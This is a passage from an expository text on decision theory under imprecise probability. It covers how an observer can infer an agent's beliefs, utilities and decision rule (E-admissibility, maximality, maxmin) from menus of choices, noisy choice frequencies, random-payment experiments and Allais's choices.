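| 0.4 chance of $100 if it rains | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 2/3 chance of $100 if it snows | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| $100 if it is dry | 0.2 | 0.20 |

If P gives some state no chance, the observer changes the bet on that state so that it pays $100 if the state occurs and gives the same lottery as before if it doesn't. This bet is worth m under P and more than m under any distribution that gives the state a positive chance. If P gives one state probability 1, the lottery becomes a sure $100, and the observer instead checks whether the agent permits the bet on that state, which is as good as a sure $100 only under P.

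It follows that no two different sets of probabilities produce the same choices under E-admissibility. One set must contain a distribution that the other lacks, and agents with the two sets will choose differently from the test menu for that distribution.

The menu that tests for a 0.5 probability of rain contains a lottery with a 0.5 chance of $100, a $100 bet on rain and a $100 bet on dry weather. An agent that considers every probability from 0.25 to 0.75 permits all three, because they are equally good at 0.5. An agent that considers only 0.25 and 0.75 rejects the lottery, because under either probability one of the bets has a 0.75 chance of winning $100.

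By gradually raising the lottery's chance of winning, the observer can find a whole gap in the agent's set of probabilities without testing every probability in it. A lottery with chance x is best only if the probability of rain lies between 1 − x and x. If the agent rejects the lottery whenever x is below 0.75, its set contains no probability strictly between 0.25 and 0.75.

The method also applies to the agent that is sure a coin's chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75, and that its tosses are independent. An even average of these two opinions gives two heads a probability of 5/16, two tails 5/16, and each mixed sequence 3/16. The test menu for this average contains a lottery with a 3/16 chance of $100, a $100 bet on each mixed sequence, and bets on two heads and on two tails that each pay $100 with chance 3/5 if they win. If the chance of heads is 0.25, the bet on two tails has a 9/16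 · 3/5 chance of paying $100, or about 0.34, which is more than 3/16. If it is 0.75, the bet on two heads has the same chance. The agent therefore rejects the lottery, which shows that the average is not in its set.

None of this works if the agent follows maximality. Such an agent permits the 0.5 chance of $100 whether its set is the full interval or only the two endpoints, because neither bet on the weather is better than the lottery under both endpoints. More generally, an act is permissible under maximality exactly when it is permissible when paired with every other act in the menu, so an observer who knows the agent's choices from pairs learns nothing more from larger menus.

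Larger menus also don't distinguish Ann from Ben. Seidenfeld and colleagues assume in this theorem that $100 is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, Ann and Ben still make the same choices from every menu, because the rescaling that turned Ann's numbers into Ben's never changes which act is best.

### Independent events and sets with gaps

Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in which filling a gap in a set of probabilities changes what the agent believes about how two events are related. Gaps can therefore matter, even though an agent unsure between 0.25 and 0.75 could easily take 0.5 seriously too.

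A patient may or may not be allergic to a drug, and the day may be sunny or cloudy. One expert gives allergy a probability of 0.4 and sun a probability of 0.2. Another gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both regard the two events as independent. There are three options:

- Treatment 1 has utility 1 if the patient is not allergic and 0 otherwise.
- Treatment 2 has utility 1 if the patient is allergic and 0 otherwise.
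- The weather plan uses treatment 2 if it is sunny and treatment 1 if it is cloudy, and costs 0.01 in utility for finding out the weather.

| Option | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Even average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Weather plan | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would choose the weather plan, so an agent that considers only their two opinions rejects it under E-admissibility. But if the agent's set of opinions must be convex, it also contains their average, under which the weather plan is best. The events are no longer independent under this average. The chance of an allergy is 0.5 overall but 0.56 if it is sunny, because the expert who expects sun also thinks an allergy more likely.

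The agent with the convex set therefore considers it permissible to pay for a weather report when deciding how to treat an allergy, although both experts consider the weather irrelevant. Levi's original version of E-admissibility, Walley's maximality and Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin all require a convex set.

One can object that the weather is relevant to someone who doesn't know which expert to trust, because a sunny day is some evidence for the second expert, who predicted it with more confidence and favours treatment 2. That is a reasonable way to think, but it treats the two experts as hypotheses with weights. An agent may be unwilling to assign such weights, and the objection gives no reason why it should.

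De Bock and de Cooman study the general requirement that an agent should never pay any amount to let an irrelevant event decide between two gambles. Under E-admissibility, an agent meets this requirement exactly when the irrelevant event and the event the gambles depend on are independent under every probability in its set. The agent can still be quite unsure how probable each event is.

Far fewer beliefs meet the requirement under maximality. It permits the weather plan even if the agent considers only the two experts' opinions, because the plan is better than treatment 1 according to expert 2 and better than treatment 2 according to expert 1. De Bock and de Cooman prove that an agent that follows maximality and is uncertain about the weather can meet the requirement only if it gives the allergy a single exact probability. They suggest that this could be an argument for E-admissibility.

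The example depends on the agent committing to a complete plan before it learns the weather. Seidenfeld and colleagues also consider a version in which the agent can either choose a treatment immediately or pay for the report and choose afterwards. They hold that a suitable rule for decisions made in stages would then rule out paying, whether or not the set is convex. So the case against convexity is weaker if the agent can decide in stages.

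### Axioms for the two rules

A representation theorem for choice functions starts from conditions that restrict which acts an agent can reject. Seidenfeld and colleagues get these conditions by adapting Anscombe and Aumann's axioms.

| Axiom | Condition on the agent |
|---|---|
| Adding acts | If it rejects an act from a menu, it still rejects the act after other acts join the menu. |
| Removing acts | If it rejects several acts, removing some of them does not make the others permissible. |
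| Independence | Mixing every act in the menu with the same further act, in the same proportion, does not change which acts it rejects. |
| Mixtures | If it rejects an act when it can also choose any mixture of the acts in the menu, it rejects the act when the mixtures are unavailable. |
| Continuity | Its rejections do not change abruptly in the limit when the acts change gradually. |
| Dominance | Replacing an act with one that is at least as good in every state does not make another rejected act permissible. Nor does removing an act when the menu still contains one at least as good in every state. |

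E-admissibility satisfies all of these axioms. Maxmin violates independence, and maximality violates the axiom on mixtures. The three weather acts show maximality's violation. An even mixture of f and g gives a 0.5 chance of $100 whatever the weather, so an agent that follows maximality rejects h when this mixture is available but permits h when the mixture is unavailable.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker converse. An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if by E-admissibility with a set of probability-utility pairs, but the utilities may vary a little with the state. For any tolerance, however small, the set contains a pair whose utility is constant to within that tolerance across states with a total probability close to one. They need an extra condition to make the utility exactly the same in every state.

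De Bock gives axioms that make it easier to see where the two rules part. He describes acts directly by their utility in each state. Both rules satisfy a group of conditions that he calls Archimedean. For example, adding the same act to every option must not change the agent's choice, and if the agent strictly prefers a gamble to nothing, it must still prefer the gamble after paying some sufficiently small fee. He then considers two further axioms:

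- A choice function is binary if an act is permissible in a menu exactly when it is permissible in every pair with another act from that menu.
- A choice function is mixing if, whenever some positive combination of several gambles is better than nothing, at least one of the gambles is better than nothing too.

De Bock proves that an Archimedean choice function follows maximality for some set of probabilities if and only if it is binary, and E-admissibility for some set if and only if it is mixing. If it is both binary and mixing, it maximises expected utility with a single probability.

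The axioms conflict over h. The agent permits h in a pair with f and in a pair with g, so a binary choice function must also permit it in the menu of three. But exchanging h for f amounts to taking the gamble f − h, and exchanging it for g amounts to taking g − h. The even average of these two gambles is worth 0.1 in every state, so it is better than nothing. A mixing choice function must therefore treat one of the two exchanges as an improvement, and so reject h.

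Giving up continuity doesn't do much to reconcile the two ideas. *Lexicographic Choice Functions* (Van Camp, de Cooman and Miranda, 2017) studies choice functions that pairwise comparisons completely determine, and adds an axiom on mixtures similar to that of Seidenfeld and colleagues. An agent with such a choice function must choose by a lexicographic probability, an ordered list of probabilities in which each one matters only when those before it leave a tie. The agent still can't be undecided in the way that the set from 0.25 to 0.75 describes.

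De Bock's theorems do not require the set to be convex or to include its boundary. He gives the example of someone who believes that a coin is unfair but doesn't know which way. Her set contains every probability of heads except 0.5. Under E-admissibility, she rejects a 0.5 chance of $100 when she could instead take a bet that pays $100 on heads or one that pays $100 on tails, because she is sure that one of the bets is better.

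### Predicting choices from a list of rejections

An observer will know only some of an agent's rejections. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, show how to work out what a finite list of them implies. Suppose the observer has learned three facts about an agent that follows E-admissibility:

1. It rejects a 0.6 chance of $100 when it can also bet $100 on rain or on dry weather.
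2. It rejects the bet on rain when the alternative is a 0.8 chance of $100.
3. It rejects the bet on dry weather when the alternative is a 0.8 chance of $100.

Let p be a probability of rain in the agent's set. Fact 1 means that p > 0.6 or 1 − p > 0.6, since one of the two bets must be better than the lottery. Facts 2 and 3 mean that p < 0.8 and 1 − p < 0.8. Because of the "or", the observer must solve two systems of inequalities. The first allows probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The largest set that fits the facts is the union of these ranges.

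A new menu contains the two bets and a sure $45, which has utility 0.6. The $45 is permissible only if some p in one of the ranges satisfies p ≤ 0.6 and 1 − p ≤ 0.6. No such p exists, so the agent must reject the $45. If the menu offered a 0.7 chance of $100 instead of the $45, each act would be best under some probability that fits the facts, so the observer could not predict any rejection.

The general algorithm works in the same way. For each rejected act, it picks an unrejected act from the same menu as the better one, which gives a system of linear inequalities for the probabilities. It then adds the inequalities that would make the act of interest the best in the new menu, and checks whether the combined system has a solution. If no combination of these picks gives a solution, the agent must reject the act of interest. Standard linear programming software can do each check.

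This procedure is deliberately cautious, because it predicts a rejection only when every set that fits the facts implies it. If the list contains only pairs, there is one system to solve, but with larger menus the number of systems can grow quickly. For example, ten rejected acts with three possible better acts each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

The algorithm can also show that an agent does not follow E-admissibility, at least with the utilities the observer has assumed. Suppose the agent above also rejects both bets when it can have a 0.55 chance of $100. Every p in its set must then lie between 0.45 and 0.55, which contradicts the earlier facts. Decadt and colleagues call such a list of choices inconsistent, because no set of probabilities could explain it.

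### The case for each rule

The best argument for maximality is that an agent should not reject an act unless it can name a better one. An agent that owns h has no reason to exchange it for f or for g. Walley interprets a preference for one gamble over another as a willingness to pay some positive price to exchange the second for the first. The agent would pay nothing to exchange h for f or for g, so on this interpretation it has no preference that could justify rejecting h.

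A supporter of E-admissibility can answer that the agent has a good reason to reject h even though it doesn't know which replacement to choose, because h is not the best act at any probability of rain. Someone who must leave a burning building by one of two doors can be sure that staying is a mistake without knowing which door is better. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Savage used a similar argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* to reject an option in a group decision because it was never the best.

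But a cautious agent might have a good reason to choose h, because h guarantees an expected utility of 0.4, while f and g could each have an expected utility of only 0.25. Levi's theory allows for caution only after the agent has removed every act that is not E-admissible. The agent may then use a criterion such as the worst case to choose among the remaining acts. Caution can therefore help it choose between f and g, but by then the agent has already removed h.

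Avoiding sure loss does not decide between maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility, because Schervish and colleagues show that under all three rules, no finite collection of gambles that the agent accepts one at a time can add up to a sure loss. They object that maxmin leads to incoherent choices when decisions come in sequence, and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* reports that Seidenfeld defended E-admissibility over maxmin on similar grounds. This objection leaves the choice between maximality and E-admissibility open.

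The arguments seem to favour E-admissibility when the agent can toss a coin, and are more evenly balanced when it cannot. Tossing a coin to choose between f and g is a specific option that is better than h. Without a coin, E-admissibility requires the agent to give up h, the safer act, for a bet that it does not think is better.

### Coin tosses

To tell which rule an agent follows, an observer has to know whether the agent can randomise. Any mixture that gives f a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than h in both rain and dry weather. If the agent can choose between the bets by tossing a coin, it will reject h under either rule, so its choice from the menu of three no longer distinguishes the rules.

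This is an instance of a general result that David Pearce proved in 1984. If an act in a finite menu is not best under any probability, some mixture of the acts in the menu is better than it in every state. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same acts if the menu includes all mixtures of its acts and the agent's set of probabilities is convex and includes its boundary.

E-admissibility and maximality can still differ if the agent's set of probabilities has gaps. An agent that considers only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 values an even mixture of f and g at 0.5 under both. E-admissibility rejects this mixture because either f or g is worth 0.75 under each probability. Maximality permits it because no other mixture of f and g is better under both. So a menu that includes mixtures can distinguish the two rules, but only for some agents.

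### Single choices

The theorems assume that the observer knows every act the agent regards as permissible, but an agent that has to choose from a menu picks only one. Picking f from the menu of three is consistent with both maximality and E-admissibility. Only a choice of h can distinguish the two rules, because no expected utility maximiser with these utilities would pick h, whatever its probability of rain. The observer can then rule out E-admissibility unless the agent made a mistake.

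An agent that follows maximality might never pick h, even though it regards h as permissible. Observing repeated choices helps only if the observer knows something about how the agent picks among permissible acts.

The observer could let the agent select as many acts as it likes, as Gerasimou did in his experiment with gift cards, but paying for the answers can change them. Suppose the agent receives one of the selected acts at random. Selecting only f and g then amounts to a coin toss between them, which is worth 0.5 whatever the probability p of rain. Adding h lowers the value to (p + (1 − p) + 0.4)/3, or about 0.47. An agent that follows maximality will therefore not select all three, although it considers all of them permissible.

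If the payment does not depend on the selection, the agent has no reason to misreport, but also no reason to think carefully.

### Exact ties

The test menus rely on acts that are exactly equally good under one probability. A slight error in the utilities would break the tie, but whether this matters depends on how far apart the sets are.

The observer doesn't need a tie to distinguish an agent with the set {0.25, 0.75} from one with the full interval between those values. If the menu also contains the $100 bets on rain and dry weather, any lottery with a chance of at least 0.5 but less than 0.75 separates the two agents. A chance of 0.6, for example, would give the right answer even if the measurements were somewhat inaccurate. More generally, if a probability lies some distance from every member of a set, the observer can make the lottery in its test menu slightly better and the agent with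 that set will still reject it.

The tie is essential when the agent considers probabilities arbitrarily close to the missing one. For example, the person who is sure a coin is unfair rules out a 0.5 probability of heads, while someone else thinks any probability is possible. When each can also bet $100 on heads or on tails, only the first rejects a 0.5 chance of $100. If the chance rises to 0.5001, both permit it, since both consider probabilities of heads so close to 0.5 that neither bet is better. If it falls to 0.4999, both reject it.

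Schervish and colleagues give an example in which even two convex sets differ in this way. The sets contain the same distributions over three states, except that one also includes a single point on the boundary, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The menu contains three acts with these utilities:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant act | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet on state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
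| Third act | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

At the extra point, all three acts have an expected utility of 0.2. Under every other distribution in the sets, the third act is worse than at least one of the others. An agent that follows E-admissibility therefore permits the third act only if its set includes the extra point. Maximality permits the same acts for both sets in every menu, so the choices of an agent that follows it never reveal which set it has. Even under E-admissibility, the observer needs the exact payoffs to tell the sets apart. If the third act's payoff in state 2 were slightly higher, both agents would permit it, and if it were slightly lower, both would reject it.

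## Learning from noisy and finite choice data

The theorems in the earlier sections assume complete data without errors, which no real observer has.

### What finitely many choices establish

Each choice rules out the preferences that would have led the agent to choose the other act. Seven choices narrowed the probability of rain to an interval 1/128 wide because the observer assumed expected utility and that probability was the only unknown. Without such an assumption, even a long list of choices may reveal nothing about a pair the agent has not faced.

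*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) gives an example that we can restate using chances of winning $100. The agent always takes the higher chance, and the observer has offered it only chances of 0.01 or more. These choices fit a utility that rises steadily with the chance of winning. They also fit a utility that is 1 when the chance is zero, falls to 0 at a chance of 0.01, and climbs back to 1 when the win is certain. An agent with the second utility would be indifferent between a sure $100 and nothing. If the observer offers smaller chances, the dip must move closer to zero, but it never has to disappear.

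*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018), an early version of the paper, has a more general result. Suppose an agent has any continuous preference over lists of payments within fixed limits. For each finite number of the agent's choices, there is a preference that fits them all perfectly, but these preferences can approach indifference between everything as the number of choices grows. The full infinite sequence of choices would still identify the agent's preference if the alternatives offered came arbitrarily close to every possible one. So a preference that fits a large finite dataset may be far from the truth, even when unlimited data would identify the true preference.

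Chambers and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if the observer restricts which preferences to consider. Each preference must be locally strict, which means that if x is at least as good as y, then some alternative very near x is strictly better than some alternative very near y. This rules out whole regions of indifference. The class of preferences must also be closed, so that preferences inside it cannot approach one outside it. The utilities with a dip violate this condition because they approach a preference in which a zero chance of winning ties with every other chance, and that preference is not locally strict. Finally, the agent must eventually face every pair of the alternatives used in the experiment, and those alternatives must come arbitrarily close to every possible alternative.

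Under these conditions, the preferences in the class that fit all the choices so far get closer to the agent's own as choices accumulate. The observer does not need to know whether the agent was indifferent in any particular pair. The theorem covers expected utility over lotteries, except for agents who are indifferent between everything. It also covers a much wider class of preferences over payments that vary with the state, provided the agent prefers more money in every state and satisfies a weak form of transitivity. The observer can therefore estimate a maxmin agent's ranking without knowing that the agent follows maxmin.

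But the estimates converge only to a ranking of acts. Ann and Ben rank all acts alike, as do the three alpha-maxmin agents with different intervals, so no number of these choices will distinguish Ann from Ben or the three agents from one another.

Chambers and colleagues also allow for mistakes. The observer draws pairs at random, and whenever the agent prefers one alternative in a pair, it must choose that alternative more than half the time. The observer then looks for the preference that disagrees with the fewest choices. This estimate converges to the agent's preference even if the observer doesn't know when or why the agent makes mistakes. But if a misleading description made the agent take the worse of two acts most of the time, the observer would count the mistake as a preference.

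Convergence can be slow. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, bound the error for agents who choose between lists of d payments, such as one payment for each state. If the agent's valuations do not change too sharply with the payments, and the class of preferences is not too rich, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of choices. Halving the bound takes 4^d times as many choices, or 16 times as many with two states and about a million times with ten. The bound applies to pairs drawn at random. An observer who picks the pairs carefully can do far better, as in the earlier elicitation from an agent that never erred.

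### When preferences converge but utilities do not

Even if the estimated preference is correct, the utilities that represent it can converge to the wrong utilities. Chambers and colleagues show this with an observer who changes the utility scale as the data grow. Suppose the true utilities of $0, $45 and $100 are 0, 0.6 and 1. At each step, the observer divides these true utilities by a larger number than before and adds a constant chosen so that the squares of the three results sum to one.

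| Divisor | $0 | $45 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.128 | 0.472 | 0.872 |
| 10 | 0.523 | 0.583 | 0.623 |
| 1,000 | 0.5768 | 0.5774 | 0.5778 |

Every row represents the same preferences, since the utility of $45 is always six tenths of the way from the utility of $0 to that of $100. But the three utilities all approach 0.577, and an agent with equal utilities for everything would be indifferent between all acts.

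To prevent this, the observer can fix the utility of the worst payment at 0 and that of the best at 1. Chambers and colleagues prove that on this scale, for acts that pay in lotteries over money, the utilities converge whenever the preferences do, if the agent never prefers less money. The formula that combines utilities across states converges too, so for a maxmin agent, the estimated set of probabilities approaches the true one. For an alpha-maxmin agent, different pairs of alpha and a set of probabilities can still give the same limiting formula.

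### Softmax choice

Counting disagreements ignores how often the agent makes each choice. Researchers who want to use these frequencies need a model of the mistakes. In a random utility model, the agent adds a random amount to the value of each act every time it chooses, and takes the act with the higher total. If the random amounts are independent and follow what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, the result is softmax choice. The agent then chooses f over g with probability

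Pr(f over g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ · (U(f) − U(g)))),

where λ is its sensitivity. With λ = 0, the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it takes the better act more and more reliably. The formula can be rearranged as

ln(Pr(f over g) / Pr(g over f)) = λ · (U(f) − U(g)).

In a logit choice model, the log odds of choosing one act over another equal the sensitivity λ times the difference in their utilities, so an observer can learn only this product from choice frequencies. Suppose an agent takes $45 over a 0.5 chance of $100 on 73% of trials. The log odds are then about 1, so λ could be 10 and the utility difference 0.1, or λ could be 1,000 and the difference 0.001. Multiplying every utility by 100 and dividing λ by 100 changes none of the frequencies.

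Setting u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1 removes this freedom. The observer can first offer a choice between a 0.6 chance and a 0.5 chance of $100, which differ in expected utility by 0.1. If the agent takes the 0.6 chance 73% of the time, λ is about 10. The 73% rate of choosing $45 then implies that u($45) is 0.6. Suppose the agent chooses a $100 bet on rain over a 0.5 chance of $100 only 12% of the time. The log-odds of choosing the bet are then about −2, so its expected utility is 0.2 lower than the lottery's, and the agent's probability of rain is 0.3.

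These numbers depend on the shape of the softmax curve. If the random amounts followed a normal distribution, the same frequencies would imply a probability of about 0.31, and the difference between the two estimates can be larger for choices that the agent makes almost every time. A safer method is to find the lottery that the agent takes over the bet half the time. That lottery's chance of winning equals the agent's probability of rain in any model where the agent takes the better option more than half the time.

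### Comparing sensitivity and risk aversion

Fixing the utility scale does not make sensitivities comparable across contexts. Suppose utility is proportional to money, with u($1) = 0.01. A 0.6 chance of $1 then has only 0.001 more expected utility than a 0.5 chance, and an agent with a sensitivity of 10 would choose it on 50.2% of trials. If the agent instead chooses it on 73% of trials, as it did with $100, the observer has to estimate a sensitivity of 1,000. This does not mean that the agent is a hundred times more careful with small prizes.

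The economist Nathaniel Wilcox proposed in 2011 dividing each utility difference by the utility difference between the best and worst prizes on offer. The sensitivity is then 10 in both cases. This is still an assumption about how mistakes depend on the stakes, and an agent that really is careless with small sums would violate it.

Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that softmax choice can also make a more risk-averse agent more likely to choose the riskier option. Economists often use the utility function x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of x if γ = 1, where a higher γ means greater risk aversion. The table applies this function, with a softmax sensitivity of 1, to a choice between a sure $45 and a gamble with an even chance of $100 or $1.

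| γ | Utility of $45 minus that of the gamble | How often the agent takes $45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.50 | 0.4% |
| 0.18 | 0.43 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.42 | 92% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 53% |

Above some level of risk aversion, a more risk-averse agent takes the safe option less often, even though its preference for the $45 has not weakened. This happens because the formula shrinks all the utility differences as γ rises, while the random amounts stay the same size. An agent that takes the $45 about 60% of the time might therefore be almost risk-neutral or strongly risk-averse.

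Setting the utility of $1 to 0 and the utility of $100 to 1 would remove the reversal for this pair, but the reversal could return for a gamble between $45 and $55. Apesteguia and Ballester favour models in which γ varies from one trial to the next. In such a model the agent always takes the option it prefers at that moment, so an agent whose γ tends to be higher takes the safe option more often.

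### Choices that vary because beliefs vary

An agent's beliefs may also change between trials. In Lu (2015), *Random Choice and Private Information*, the agent receives information before each choice, forms a probability over states, and maximises expected utility. The observer sees the choice but not the information. The agent's utility function stays the same and does not depend on the state. Lu proves that the frequencies of choices between pairs of acts determine both how often the agent holds each belief and its utility function, up to positive affine rescaling of the latter.

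The proof uses options with a fixed utility t in every state, such as a lottery with chance t of $100. An agent choosing between this lottery and a $100 bet on rain takes the bet whenever its probability of rain is above t, so the share of trials in which it takes the bet is the share in which its probability is above t. The observer can trace the whole distribution of beliefs by varying t.

The table shows how often three agents would take the bet. The first has a probability of 0.25 on half the trials and 0.75 on the other half. The second has probabilities spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. The third always has a probability of 0.5 but makes softmax mistakes, with a sensitivity of 8.5.

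| Chance t of $100 | Beliefs of 0.25 or 0.75 | Beliefs spread evenly | Fixed belief of 0.5 with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 90% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The first two agents have the same average belief and the same highest and lowest beliefs, yet at t = 0.3 the first takes the bet in half the trials and the second in nine tenths. The first is better informed if its beliefs respond properly to evidence, because better information moves beliefs further from their average. Lu shows how to compare how well informed any two agents are by checking whose choices are more dispersed. An observer who also records the weather can test whether the agent's beliefs match how often it rains.

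The last two columns are much harder to tell apart, and an observer who used only these choices could easily mistake errors for changing beliefs. Lotteries with known chances can help distinguish the two. If only beliefs vary, the agent never takes a 0.4 chance of $100 over a 0.5 chance, but the third agent does so on 30% of trials.

With three states, the observer also needs to know which probabilities occur together. Suppose one agent's probabilities for rain, snow and dry weather are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) on half the trials and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) on the rest. A second agent's are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) on half the trials and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) on the rest. The two agents choose a bet on rain over any given lottery equally often, and the same is true of a bet on snow. But if they can choose between a bet on "rain or snow" and a 0.7 chance of the same prize, the first agent takes the bet half the time and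 the second never does. In general, the observer has to offer acts with many combinations of payments.

The same frequencies could come from a group of people who never change their minds. If half the group always gives rain a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, the pooled choices match the table's second column. Lu allows both interpretations, and the observer needs to follow individuals to decide between them.

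Strictly, Lu's theorem does not cover the agent whose belief is 0.25 on half its trials and 0.75 on the other half. He assumes that any two acts are tied with probability zero or one. When this agent's belief is 0.25, it is indifferent between the bet and a 0.25 chance of $100, and the model would have to specify how it chooses on those trials.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, remove this restriction by adding an explicit rule for breaking ties, which may be random and may differ between menus. Whatever the rule, the share of trials in which the agent takes the bet lies between the share in which its probability is above t and the share in which its probability is at least t. The agent with two beliefs therefore takes the bet on 50% to 100% of trials at t = 0.25, and on 0% to 50% at t = 0.75. At every other t the two limits are equal, so the choices still identify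 the distribution of beliefs, though they may not identify the tie-breaking rule.

Cheung and Wang mainly study an agent that expects others to judge its choice with hindsight, such as a doctor who might later have to explain why she did not use the treatment that turned out best. In their model, fear of this criticism affects which menu of options the doctor wants to have, but not which option she then chooses from it. Her choices from menus therefore reveal her beliefs but not her fear. An observer can measure the fear only by also learning how she ranks the menus.

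### Changing beliefs and sets of probabilities

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that pairwise preferences cannot distinguish the set {0.25, 0.75} from the whole interval between them. That finding concerns agents that follow unanimity preference, which consider all the probabilities in their set on every trial. An agent in Lu's model holds one probability at a time, so it can rank any two acts on each trial, and the frequencies of its choices show how often it uses each probability.

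Forced choices can still make the two kinds of agent look alike. Suppose the second agent's set is the whole interval and it tosses a coin whenever it cannot rank two acts. It then takes the bet on half the trials for every t between 0.25 and 0.75, just like the agent whose belief alternates between the two ends. The two agents' choice frequencies also match for every other pair of acts, apart from ties, because the interval agent lacks a preference exactly when the two ends of the interval imply opposite rankings. An observer who applied Lu's theorem to the interval agent's choices would wrongly infer that its belief alternates between the two ends.

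A menu like the one that separated the two sets under E-admissibility can reveal the mistake. An agent with alternating beliefs never takes a 0.6 chance of $100 when it could instead choose a bet that pays $100 if it rains or one that pays $100 if it stays dry. An agent whose set of beliefs is the whole interval sometimes takes that chance if it picks at random among permissible acts.

### Paying for one choice drawn at random

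Estimating choice frequencies requires many questions, and experimenters often pay for only one of them, drawn at random. This gives an expected utility maximiser no reason to misreport, since each answer affects the payment only if its question is drawn. But an ambiguity-averse agent may use one answer to hedge another.

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and an agent follows maxmin with probabilities of red from 0.25 to 0.75. In one question, the agent chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and a lottery with a 0.4 chance of $100. In the other, it chooses between a bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black and a lottery with a 0.4 chance of $100. Faced with either question alone, the agent values the bet as a 0.25 chance of $100 and takes the lottery.

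Suppose a coin toss decides which question counts. If the agent has bet on red in one and black in the other, exactly one of its bets wins, so it has an even chance of being paid.

| Answers | Chance of $100 if the ball is red | If it is black | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bet on red, and the lottery | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Bet on black, and the lottery | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.325 |
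| Both lotteries | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The agent's best option is to choose both bets. It would choose them over any lottery with a chance of winning below 0.5. An observer who took these choices at face value would therefore conclude that the agent gives each colour a probability of 0.5 and is not averse to ambiguity.

The hedge depends on the agent thinking of the coin toss as coming after the draw from the urn. If the agent thinks of the coin as landing first, it expects to be left with a single bet on an unknown urn, worth 0.25 whichever bet that is, so both lotteries are better. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, make this distinction in general. Randomising after the state is settled can even out payoffs between states, but randomising beforehand cannot. An experimenter could therefore try to remove the hedge by drawing the question before the subject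 answers and keeping it in a sealed envelope, but this works only if the subject thinks about the two events in that order. A subject who considers only the overall chance of winning for each colour will still find 0.5.

In Akita and Nakamura's model, an agent can narrow its set of probabilities through mental effort. Paying for only one question, chosen by a coin toss, can then distort the answers even if the coin lands first. A question that counts only half the time gives the agent half as much reason to narrow its set, so a bet may look worse than it would if the experimenter asked about it alone.

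Some people do seem to hedge. An experiment that Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li published in 2022 suggests that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined the questions into one problem, while the other half treated each separately. If that is typical, experiments that pay for one choice picked at random can miss a good deal of ambiguity aversion. The observer can avoid the problem by asking each person a single question and paying for the answer, but then has to compare different people instead of several choices by the same person.

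## When the decision rule is unknown as well

An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs, its values and its rule for combining them. The earlier methods usually assumed that the observer knew the rule, but an observer may know none of the three.

### Allais's choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries that create this difficulty even when every chance is known.

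| Choice | Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 2 | C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Suppose the utility of nothing is 0, that of $5 million is 1, and that of $1 million is v. An expected utility maximiser prefers A to B only if v > 0.1 + 0.89v, which means v is above 10/11. It prefers D to C only if 0.1 > 0.11v, which means v is below 10/11, so no value of v fits both choices.

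One explanation is that these people follow a different rule. Replacing a 0.89 chance of $1 million with nothing turns A into C and B into D, so the reversal violates the independence axiom. Allais thought a reasonable person could violate the axiom by giving special weight to certainty.

Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, traced the choices to incomplete preferences instead. Suppose a person hasn't settled how good $1 million is compared with $5 million, and their candidate values of v run from 0.85 to 0.95. They then have no preference between A and B, or between C and D, and need some other way to choose. A is the cautious choice, because B might leave them with nothing. C and D both could too, so between those they may take the larger prize. Neither choice expresses a preference, so the two together do not violate independence.

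An observer can even keep expected utility as the decision rule by describing the consequences more finely. Suppose v is 0.9, but getting nothing after turning down a certain million has a utility of −0.2 because of regret. B is then worth 0.1 + 0.801 − 0.002 = 0.899, slightly less than A's 0.9, while D is worth 0.1 and C is worth 0.099.

The two choices alone fit all three explanations, though the observer could look for signs of indecision by offering small bonuses or a chance to postpone the choice. The observer also cannot easily rely on common sense to tell which choices are mistakes. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

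### Planners and rewards

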